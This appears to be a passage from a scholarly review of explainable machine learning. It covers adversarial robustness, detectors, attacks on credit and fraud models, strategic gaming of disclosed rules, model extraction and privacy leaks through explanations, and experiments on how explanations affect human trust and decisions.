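In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) tested whether readable gradients make a network robust. They gave each training image a target saliency map and trained the network to have a small gradient that pointed in the same direction as the map. The best targets came from an adversarially trained network. They smoothed these targets by averaging the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image and removing the faint parts.

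They also trained several control networks. One used targets from an ordinary network, another used the robust network's maps with the pixels shuffled, and another had only a gradient penalty and no target. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, under attacks that could change each colour value by up to 4 or 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Changes of up to 4 | Changes of up to 8 |
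|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty only | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Smoothed maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Shuffled maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Smoothed maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

People cannot interpret the shuffled maps, but networks trained on them still classified 29.2% of the altered images correctly, because the training also shrank their gradients. Training on maps with the pixels in their original order raised this to 46.6%. Noack and colleagues conclude that the interpretability of the gradients is a crucial factor in robustness.

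However, the maps that helped came from a network that was already robust, so they carried information about which pixels a robust network relies on. Smoothed maps from an ordinary network did slightly worse than shuffled ones, although some of the smoothed maps marked recognisable parts such as a bird's head. This suggests that looking sensible is not enough for a map to help.

Noack and colleagues reply that smoothing the robust network's maps, which makes them easier to read, improved the result from 39.9% to 46.6%. This is some evidence that readability helps, though smoothing may simply have made the maps easier to learn. They do not recommend the method as a defence, because it requires an adversarially trained network to supply the maps. That network was also more accurate and more robust than the ones that learned from it.

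The evidence that robustness produces clearer maps is stronger. Training against attacks that can move every input by up to e works partly as a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, the same sum that produced 0.8e in the loan applicant example. This penalty tends to push many entries to zero, so the map highlights only a few pixels.

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that formalises this intuition for networks with a single hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. In the limit where the amount of data and the size of the network grow while the permitted alteration shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects one of the most accurate classifiers, favouring those with a small average gradient sum and low complexity.

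Experiments suggest that adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel also makes gradients sparser in the much larger networks people use for photographs. Larger alterations in training produced sparser gradients. Limiting the total length of the change instead did not increase sparsity. The training had no goal related to readability, so the sparser gradient maps were a by-product of robustness. A sparse map only narrows down the list of pixels, and people may still not understand what the network computes from them.

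### Using explanations to catch attacks

If an attack works by exploiting patterns that mean nothing to people, it may leave traces in how the model reaches its answer. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector for face recognition on this premise. It works as follows:

1. The researchers replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and record which of the network's units react strongly.
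2. They paste the original nose into photographs of other people, and record which units barely change.
3. Units on both lists count as nose units. The researchers find units for the eyes and mouth in the same way.
4. They build a second copy of the network that strengthens all these units and weakens the rest.
5. If the two networks name different people for a new photograph, the detector rejects it as an attack.

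Tao and colleagues reported that a detector that used interpretability caught 94% of adversarial examples from seven kinds of attack and wrongly rejected 9.91% of ordinary photographs. An existing detector that did not use interpretability caught 55% and wrongly rejected 23.3%.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) then re-evaluated the detector. The detector caught none of Carlini's adversarial examples, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. In that test, it was more likely to reject an unaltered photograph than an adversarial one.

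A later reply, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023), reports that the detector is very sensitive to its settings and that it still works against Carlini's attack when those settings are changed. It also calls both earlier evaluations incomplete. This makes the 0% result seem less conclusive, but it doesn't show that the detector is robust, because an attacker who knows the new settings can adapt to them. Carlini also expected an attack aimed at the detector to succeed with less effort.

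*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) starts from the premise that accurate predictions should rely on features people understand, such as the eyes and nose. This premise is also weaker than it looks, because the detector checks only whether two related networks agree. An altered photograph that misleads both networks passes, whatever features they used.

Even with the original figures, most alarms would be false in a system where attacks are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 photographs were attacks, the detector would catch 9 of them and reject about 990 honest users, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be a real attack. A bank screening card payments would face the same problem.

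More recent work uses explanations during training instead. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME to look for image features that an ordinary network should not rely on. The method flags a feature if LIME gives it a large attribution that a reference network doesn't support, if the output is very sensitive to it, or if its attribution varies a lot between similar images. It then masks the flagged features, penalises the network's gradients on them and adds adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 71.4% of images correctly under a standard multi-step attack, compared with 44.1% for the baseline.

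They tested the network with two standard attacks and report none adapted to the defence. The detector for faces also looked good until someone else attacked it, so the improvement needs a tougher test. The method also includes adversarial training, and they compare only the finished network with the baseline, so it is unclear whether LIME added anything to what adversarial training would have achieved alone.

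They also derive a minimum size for successful attacks, but the formula sets the gradients on flagged features to zero. The method only makes them small, and small gradients add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if the gradient on each were 0.01, an attacker who could change every value by e would still gain about 31e.

### Attacks on credit and fraud models

Attacks on financial records are more constrained than attacks on images. A pixel can take almost any value, but a loan record has to make sense, and a borrower can change only some of it. Tests that ignore these limits can be misleading.

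In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked more than 200 neural networks on five tasks: credit scoring, predicting survival in intensive care, and detecting phishing, malware and hijacked computers. Their attack combined gradients with a trial-and-error search, and the altered records had to obey each dataset's rules. These are the results for five types of network on the credit data, before the researchers added synthetic training records.

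| Network | Ordinary training, unaltered data | Ordinary training, under attack | Adversarial training, unaltered data | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, all five models had similar accuracy, but under attack it ranged from 0% to 53.6%. A lender who compared them only on past loans would not have seen this difference. The most robust model, STG, learns which inputs to use. This fits the idea that a model with fewer inputs gives attackers less to change, but on the intensive-care data a different network did best. Adversarial training made two of the credit models far more robust and ruined two others, so developers who use it need to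 check the result.

Simonetto and colleagues also found that, after ordinary training, a network's robustness to attacks that did not have to follow the data's rules was unrelated to its robustness to attacks that did.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, examined this problem more closely with four public datasets on card fraud, online fraud and loan default. The loan data contain a rule that links the monthly instalment to the size of the loan L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

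instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of about $332. If an attacker lowers the loan to $9,000 but leaves the instalment at $332, the lender's software can reject the record before the model scores it, because the two don't match. An attacker who knows the rule also changes the instalment to $299.

Zeng and colleagues attacked the same neural network in several ways, counted the predictions that changed while the record remained valid, and averaged the results over three training runs.

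| How the attack treats the rules | Loan data | Online fraud data |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them; the researchers discard invalid records afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repairs the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repairs the record and changes only what an attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

On the loan data, the attack was bad at producing valid records, so a lender who used the first method would have wrongly concluded that the network was almost impossible to fool.

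The count rose again when the attack could change fewer inputs because every record it produced was then valid. In the second row, only 73% of the changed predictions came from valid records, so the attack must have changed about 2,830 in total. This total stayed almost the same when the attack could change only what borrowers report or choose, such as their income and the amount, purpose and length of the loan. Being able to change the credit bureau's records had therefore hardly helped the attack. The online fraud model relied more on data that customers can't change, so the same restriction removed nearly all the successful attacks.

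These counts are not estimates of real fraud, because they include decisions changed from approval to refusal, which no borrower wants. Zeng and colleagues also limit the attack by the size of each input change in standardised units, without considering what the change would cost a fraudster or how likely a lender would be to check it.

They then compared defences by how well the model ranked the bad cases above the good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1. On the loan data, where 20% of borrowers default, a random ranking scores about 0.20. The undefended network scored 0.308 on unaltered records but 0.105, worse than random, under the most restricted attack. With adversarial training, it scored 0.316 under the same attack. Cutting off extreme input values, a simple form of input checking, left the score at 0.105.

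Adversarial training was also the best defence for the neural network on the two other datasets that had rules of this kind. The remaining dataset, on card fraud, had no such rules, and adversarial training did not help there. None of the defences used explanations.

Robustness also varied widely among models too complex for people to interpret. In a separate test on the loan data, an attack that used only the models' outputs changed about 2,800 of the neural network's predictions but only about 290 of those from XGBoost, a large collection of decision trees. One reason may be that a tree's output changes only when an input crosses one of its cut-offs. Neither benchmark reports separate results for a short scorecard, a small tree or an additive model, so a lender can't use them to judge whether switching to one would reduce fraud.

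Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the inputs a model relies on overlap with those an attacker can change. With a readable formula, a developer can see at once that two of the loan score's three inputs are self-reported and together give an applicant 0.8e, and can decide to check payslips. With a black box, the developer can learn this by running an attack that changes only the self-reported inputs, which requires no explanation of the model.

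## What explanations give away to applicants and attackers

The loan score's formula is as useful to an applicant who wants to beat it as to a developer who wants to protect it. Even from one counterfactual explanation, the applicant whose score was −0.14 learns that 0.28 more income would have been enough. That applicant could look for better-paid work or simply report a higher income next time.

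Some companies therefore keep readable models secret. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* that Fair Isaac withholds its exact credit formula to make gaming harder. The company's staff can still read the formula, so a model can be interpretable to its owner and secret from everyone else. The objection applies to disclosing the model, and how serious it is depends on what people do with the information.

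### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that predicts pupils' success from the number of books in their parents' home. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books, which raises their child's predicted success without improving the child's prospects.

Wang and colleagues separate causal inputs, which affect the outcome, from correlational ones, which are only associated with it. Changing a correlational input is always gaming, as when the loan applicant registers at a cousin's address. But an applicant can raise their reported income either by getting a better job, which makes repayment easier, or by submitting a false payslip, which doesn't. Both raise the score by the same amount, and the counterfactual "raise income by 0.28" doesn't distinguish between them, so the bank has to check whether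 the income is real.

### A game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game. The institution first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each applicant then decides whether to change their record, at a cost that both sides know. The applicant wants to be accepted while keeping that cost low, and the institution wants its decisions to be right about the applicants' original records.

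Suppose approval is worth £200 to every loan applicant, and gaming the score costs £100 for each 0.1 added. With the threshold at 0, applicants with honest scores between −0.2 and 0 will game the score to get approved. The applicant at −0.14 pays £140 and gets the loan.

A bank that expects this can raise the threshold to 0.2. The same applicant would now have to pay £340 for something worth £200, so they give up. Someone with an honest score of 0.05 pays £150 and gets through. The bank approves the same people it would have approved if nobody gamed, but those with honest scores between 0 and 0.2 now have to game to get a loan they already deserved.

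This works neatly because the cost depends only on how far the score moves. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for a broader class of costs, in which each record has a cost that doesn't depend on where the applicant started. Given enough examples, its accuracy gets arbitrarily close to the best possible. They proved that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their approach with simulated gaming on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

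The model doesn't account for applicants who really improve. It scores every decision against the applicant's original record, so a loan to a borrower who has really found a better job counts as an error.

### What disclosure cost in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured gaming in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as digital lenders there do. The researchers then offered rewards, for example up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from a person's phone use that they had a high income. They also varied how much participants knew about the rule behind the guess.

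When participants knew the rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. The researchers also built models that accounted for gaming, using estimates of how hard each habit was to change. They made these estimates by paying randomly chosen participants to change particular habits. Disclosing the rule reduced these models' performance by only about 8%.

People found it easier to change their outgoing calls and texts than their incoming ones, and easier to change simple quantities, such as average call length, than complex ones, such as the variation in call length. This complicates the design of short scorecards, because the inputs that are easiest to understand may also be the easiest to game.

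The experiment shows that people respond to a disclosed rule, but its figures may not apply to lending. Participants had no loan to repay, and copying rich people's phone use doesn't make anyone richer, so no real improvement could offset the gaming.

### When openness helps the institution

Wang and colleagues argue that a firm can gain from publishing its hiring rule even if applicants game it as much as they can. In their model, a firm wants to hire talented people but can't observe talent. It sees one causal input, education, which makes workers more productive and is easier for talented people to get. It also sees one correlational input that applicants can change with almost no effort, such as whether they wear glasses. While the rule is secret, applicants don't know which correlational input the firm uses.

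The following invented numbers satisfy the model's assumptions. Half of 100 applicants are talented. A talented worker produces 16, any other worker produces 0, and the wage is 10. Education adds 3 to output, and it costs a talented applicant 5 and anyone else 12. Eighty percent of the talented applicants and 20% of the rest wear glasses.

If the firm keeps its hiring rule secret, it hires everyone with glasses. A talented applicant already has an 80% chance of a job, so education could add at most 20 percentage points. That gain is worth 2, but education costs 5, so nobody gets one. Once the firm publishes the rule, everyone puts on glasses, and glasses no longer predict talent. Talented applicants now need education to stand out, and education costs the other applicants more than the job pays.

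| | Secret rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Talented applicants hired | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Other applicants hired | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Firm's profit | 140 | 450 |
| Applicants' wages minus education costs | 500 | 250 |

The published rule predicts talent perfectly, while the secret one was correct for 80% of applicants. But publishing the rule leaves applicants worse off. Even the talented ones lose on average, because each could expect a payoff of 8 under the secret rule and now gets 5.

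The result depends on the cost of education. If it cost talented applicants 11, nobody would acquire it, and publication would leave the firm unable to tell applicants apart. The average applicant would produce 8 for a wage of 10, so the firm would hire nobody and lose its profit of 140. If education cost talented applicants only 1, they would already have it and publication would change nothing. The firm and the applicants can both gain only if education is moderately expensive for everyone, slightly less so for talented people, and adds enough to productivity.

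The model implies that a lender benefits from openness only if its score includes something like education, which reliable borrowers can improve more easily than others and which makes repayment more likely. Income backed by payslips might qualify. The model is purely theoretical, though, and assumes that the firm can keep its scoring completely secret until it chooses to disclose it.

### Why secrecy does not stop gaming

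Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem," because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) mention a German campaign that collected people's credit data to reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit score. They then ask what happens when applicants game a rule they have only guessed.

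Suppose the bank that raised its threshold to 0.2 keeps the new threshold secret, and applicants guess that it is 0.15. Those with honest scores between 0 and 0.15 raise them only to 0.15, and those between 0.15 and 0.2 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank refuses all of them, although it would have approved them all if it had published the threshold. An error of 0.05 in the guess is therefore enough to deny loans to everyone with an honest score between 0 and 0.2.

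Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in errors the price of opacity. They estimated it with simulated gaming on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending platform, treating the platform's risk scores as the right answers. When applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy made the bank's rule about 9 percentage points less accurate. The loss was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions.

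People with few contacts did worst, since they had less to learn from. With very small samples, roughly half the creditworthy applicants who would have been approved under a published rule were refused because the rule was secret. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with an honest record. But nearly all of this applicant's contacts had been refused, so the applicant drew the wrong conclusion, altered the record and was refused too.

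The price of opacity can also be negative, because an applicant's wrong guess sometimes cancels out one of the bank's own errors. The comparison also assumes that the bank has already adjusted its rule for gaming by applicants who know it, which gives the bank good reason to publish. A bank with an ordinary model has more to lose by publishing, as was the case with the standard models in Kenya.

Banks also make these decisions repeatedly and update their rules. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study applicants who know the past rules but not the current one, like students who know last year's admission cutoffs. The applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it.

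Shao and colleagues proved that hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes. In some settings the factor is on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. In others it is on the order of the largest number of different honest records that gaming can turn into the same record. Some of the extra mistakes arise because applicants change their records in ways that don't help them, which makes it harder for the institution to learn their honest records.

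These results describe the worst case, in which the sequence of applicants is chosen to cause as many errors as possible. The proofs also assume that some fixed rule would make no mistakes if applicants knew it, which no lender can expect. The results undermine the idea that hiding a rule is always the cautious choice, but they can't be used to predict how many extra bad loans a bank would make if it hid its rule.

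### Copying a model

Someone who can query a model may be able to copy it. A rival could then avoid the cost of developing its own, and a fraudster could test fraud attempts on the copy without the bank noticing.

Simple models are easy to copy even without explanations. The loan score has three weights and a constant, which is 0 here. An attacker can work out all four numbers from the scores of four applicants, as long as the applicants' inputs do not all lie in one plane. With an explanation that gives the gradient, the attacker needs only one query instead of four, because the gradient consists of the three weights and the score can then be used to find the constant.

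An explanation can save an attacker far more queries when the model is complicated. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or uncover private data. In one of these studies, a copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the predicted digit.

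Counterfactuals can reveal just as much about models made of decision trees. The nearest input that changes a tree's decision lies at one of its cut-offs, so each counterfactual reveals a cut-off. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, proved that an attacker can use them to build an exact copy of a decision tree or a random forest, which combines many trees. They tested their method on trees trained on data about credit, income, student performance and re-arrest, and on forests trained on the re-arrest data. For single trees, it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the earlier exact method.

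Their attacker can ask for the nearest counterfactual within any chosen range of inputs. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that real services rarely offer this. But less exact counterfactuals are not necessarily safer. With two older copying methods, Khouna and colleagues got better copies of the model from approximate counterfactuals than from optimal ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied. Oksuz and colleagues also report that several diverse counterfactuals reveal more about the model than a single one does. This is a drawback of Wachter and colleagues' advice to offer people several.

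Magara and colleagues tested whether SHAP and LIME help an attacker copy models that use tabular data. They started with an existing attack that uses explanations to choose its next queries, and changed one component at a time across six datasets and five types of model.

The attack used the explanations' ranking of inputs to decide which ones to vary. On average, this worked no better than choosing inputs at random. Copies made using SHAP's ranking agreed with the original 0.16 percentage points less often than copies made using random choices, and those made using LIME's ranking agreed 0.64 points less often. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

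LIME also divides each numeric input into ranges and reports the edges of the range that contains the case. These edges helped much more, raising agreement by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points on a dataset about crops. On the income data, which most resemble a lender's, they changed agreement by less than 3 points in either direction. By default the edges are quartiles of the background data, so attackers with similar data can calculate their own. Where LIME's edges had clearly helped, the attackers' own worked about as well. The service's edges were better, by about 5 points, only when the attacker had data on a small share of the classes the model predicts.

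Magara and colleagues then built an attack that uses no explanations. Its copies agreed with the original model in 80.1% of cases on average, compared with 76.3% for the attack that used LIME. It did worse on tables containing only categories, and it assumes that the service returns probabilities and that the attacker knows the type of model. Under those conditions, a bank gains little protection by withholding SHAP or LIME explanations if it still returns exact probabilities.

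### Personal data in an explanation

An explanation can also reveal the inputs of the person it is about. Someone who knows the loan score's weights and the average inputs can work out an applicant's inputs from a report that lists only the attributions +0.20, +0.06 and −0.28. Dividing each attribution by its weight and adding the average gives 0.4 for income, 0.2 for years employed and an address in district 1. Oksuz and colleagues describe a proof that this works for any linear model with exact Shapley values. Another study in their survey partly reconstructed people's inputs from reports produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM's commercial services.

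Leaving a sensitive trait out of the model doesn't fully keep it private. In the invented population, 24% of all applicants belong to group B and live in district 1, and 6% belong to group A and live there. An attribution of −0.28 to district therefore raises the probability that the applicant belongs to group B from 40% to 80%. One of the surveyed studies inferred race and sex from explanations in this way, even when the model did not use them. The same correlation can help an auditor find proxies and a snooper infer someone's ethnicity.

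Explanations can sometimes reveal whose records a model was trained on. On one set of credit data, an attack based on counterfactuals identified about 5% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those who were not, but several attacks on other datasets were barely better than guessing.

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. They also warn that many studies changed the attack when they added explanations, which makes the explanations look more dangerous than they are. In one case, a new attack did much better than older attacks even without explanations.

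Each defence protects against only some leaks. Training a model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence it, helps hide who was in the training data. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the model or protect a new applicant whose report leaks. Query limits slow copying but don't protect reports from theft, which calls for restricted access and early deletion.

### Who receives the explanation

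The risk depends on who gets the explanation and how detailed it is. An auditor looking for bias may need either the whole formula, or unlimited queries and data on applicants' ethnicity. A bank can provide these under a confidentiality agreement without revealing them to applicants. This works only if the auditor has no stake in the decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite research from Colombia, for example, where local officials learned the formula that determined who qualified for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

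A loan officer who advises on individual cases needs much less than the formula. A report could show the officer that the address counted heavily against an applicant without giving the figure −0.28. Less precise reports make it harder to reconstruct someone's inputs, although this one would still reveal the district. An officer who wants to help a customer, or who earns commission on loans, might also pass on what the officer learns about the rule from the reports.

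Applicants have the strongest incentive to game the model, but the decision also affects them, and the law may entitle them to an explanation. A bank that checks payslips can safely tell the refused applicant that 0.28 more income would have been enough. But each such letter reveals a point exactly on the bank's threshold. If three applicants compare letters and their points don't lie on one line, they can work out the whole approval rule.

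The district is harder to disclose safely, because some applicants may respond by registering at a relative's address. But if the bank leaves the district out of its explanations, applicants have no reason to challenge its use.

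## Experiments with people: explanations, trust and the quality of decisions

Because explanations can raise a loan officer's trust in a model without improving the officer's decisions, experimenters have to measure trust and reliance separately.

### What a trust score can show

Atf and Lewis pooled the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). The results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so some explanations may raise trust considerably and others not at all.

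Atf and Lewis don't make clear what went into this figure. They write that they excluded qualitative and mixed-methods studies that reported no statistics, but they also count 30 studies that used interviews or observation to measure trust. Those 30 may have turned their observations into numbers, though the paper doesn't explain how. A bigger problem is that the analysis doesn't measure whether the systems deserved the trust. An explanation that persuaded people to trust a bad model would strengthen the correlation as much as one that helped them recognise a good one.

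He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, measured trust and reliance in an experiment on loans. They gave 306 people 11 facts about each applicant and asked whether the applicant was creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw a model's advice and could change their minds. Some could look up explanations, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, on a dashboard. Others got the same kinds of explanation by chatting with an assistant.

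The chat raised people's trust and somewhat improved their understanding of the model. But both groups relied too much on the model, and this over-reliance was worse when a language model powered the chat. He et al. suspect that interactive explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the model.

### Measuring reliance case by case

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, people decided alone before they saw the advice, as in the loan experiment. Without that first decision, an experimenter can't tell whether someone followed correct advice or would have reached the same answer anyway.

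Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications alone and then sees advice that is correct for 80 of them. The table shows invented results for the officer's final decisions, with and without explanations.

| Officer's first decision | Model's advice | Cases | Right in the end, no explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 18 | 14 |
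| Right | Wrong | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 | 81 |

Only the two middle rows show how the officer handles disagreement. Without explanations, the officer accepts the model's correction in 18 of 22 cases (82%) but resists its mistakes in only 3 of 12 (25%). With explanations, the officer accepts 64% of the corrections and resists 75% of the mistakes. The officer agrees with the model in 83 cases instead of 93 and might well report less trust in it, but makes two more correct decisions.

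Raees and Papangelis found little consensus among researchers on which of these measures to use. They also found that 20 of the 22 experiments tested laypeople or online workers. The argument for explanations depends on the assumption that people can judge whether a model's reasons make sense, but these participants may know too little about the task to do so.

### Apartment prices with a visible formula

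Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total, who estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers randomly varied whether a participant's model used two inputs or eight, and whether the participant could see its weights. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

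The smaller model added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Those who had a model went through three steps for each apartment:

1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw its prediction and rated their confidence in it.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

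People who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-input black box. Following them more closely would have improved their estimates, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions. People also expressed slightly more confidence in the visible two-input model than in the eight-input black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. That difference was no longer significant in the second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

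The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large error. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model doesn't compare bathrooms with bedrooms, so it added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and predicted a price that was far too high. In both experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people with a black-box model. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model gave better estimates than people with one.

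Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. Guessing the model's prediction first might also have anchored people to a high price. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model. Visible weights then no longer made people worse at correcting the errors. The researchers also measured how far people moved their estimates towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway. On average, people moved about as far towards the small visible model as towards the large hidden one.

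The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step and warned half the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Participants who were not warned were again worse at correcting the error when they could see the weights. Those who were warned corrected the error more, and seeing the weights made no significant difference.

The distraction explanation fits these results well. It also suggests simple remedies, such as having loan officers record their own view before they see the score, or flagging unusual applications. However, the participants were not property professionals, and those with the two-input model could see six facts that the model ignored, which may have made them doubt it.

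The researchers saw from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they invented an apartment to exploit this error. Seeing the weights therefore helped people who studied the model as a whole but hindered those who used it one case at a time. This result is more encouraging for Rudin's auditors and developers than for the judges who would consult a readable model in court.

### Doctors with and without explanations

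Doctors can use their expertise to interpret an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model that looks for signs dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole. The model diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of these signs, and it marks them on the image. They tested it with 116 clinicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version with 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements.

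*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The explanations were saliency maps. The table shows how often the doctors in each experiment were right. The dermatology figures average the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that doctors identified correctly.

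| Experiment | No advice | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Dermatology, 2025 | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Neurosurgery | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The advice itself clearly helped in the two experiments that tested it. Only the 2025 study found a statistically significant further gain from explanations. Of the changes the neurosurgeons made in response to the saliency maps, 31% were wrong.

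In the 2024 study, explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the model by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but did not clearly improve their accuracy. The clinicians agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63.0% without, although this difference could be due to chance. The system also displayed a certainty level for its diagnoses, but the clinicians' average trust on a ten-point scale was almost the same when that level was high (6.95) as when it was low (6.96). Their trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't.

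Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons why the 2025 study found a gain. Its model was more accurate than the earlier study's. Its dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, whereas the earlier participants also had to rate their trust and confidence each time. The newer system showed only the explanation it was most confident in, while the older one showed every sign it had detected.

The order of the tests is another possible reason. The 2025 participants always saw the advice alone first, then the same 16 images with explanations at least two weeks later. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but practice with the task could still have helped. The gain was also small. With eight melanomas and eight harmless moles, one more correct diagnosis adds 6.25 points, so a gain of 2.8 points is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.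 The 2024 gain was 0.9 points, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of explanations in medical imaging, and their totals look more encouraging. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and the reviewers counted 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions. But one of those 23 is the neurosurgery experiment, for which they report a rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. The advice alone produced 5.2 of those 6 points. Because the count of 23 mixes the effect of advice with the effect of explanations, it can't show how often explanations help.

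Most of the studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop doctors from accepting wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made matters worse, and the other two found no effect or a mixed one. The reviewers describe only one study as a real-time trial in routine care. In it, 45 emergency doctors received a model's predictions and saliency maps for chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses.

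### Three forms of advice from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, avoided the problem of test order by assigning 101 American radiologists to four groups at random. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in different forms:

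- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

| Form of advice | GPT-4's first choice was right | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong advice that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
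| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column reflect whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. It also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points, which looks like strong evidence for explanations.

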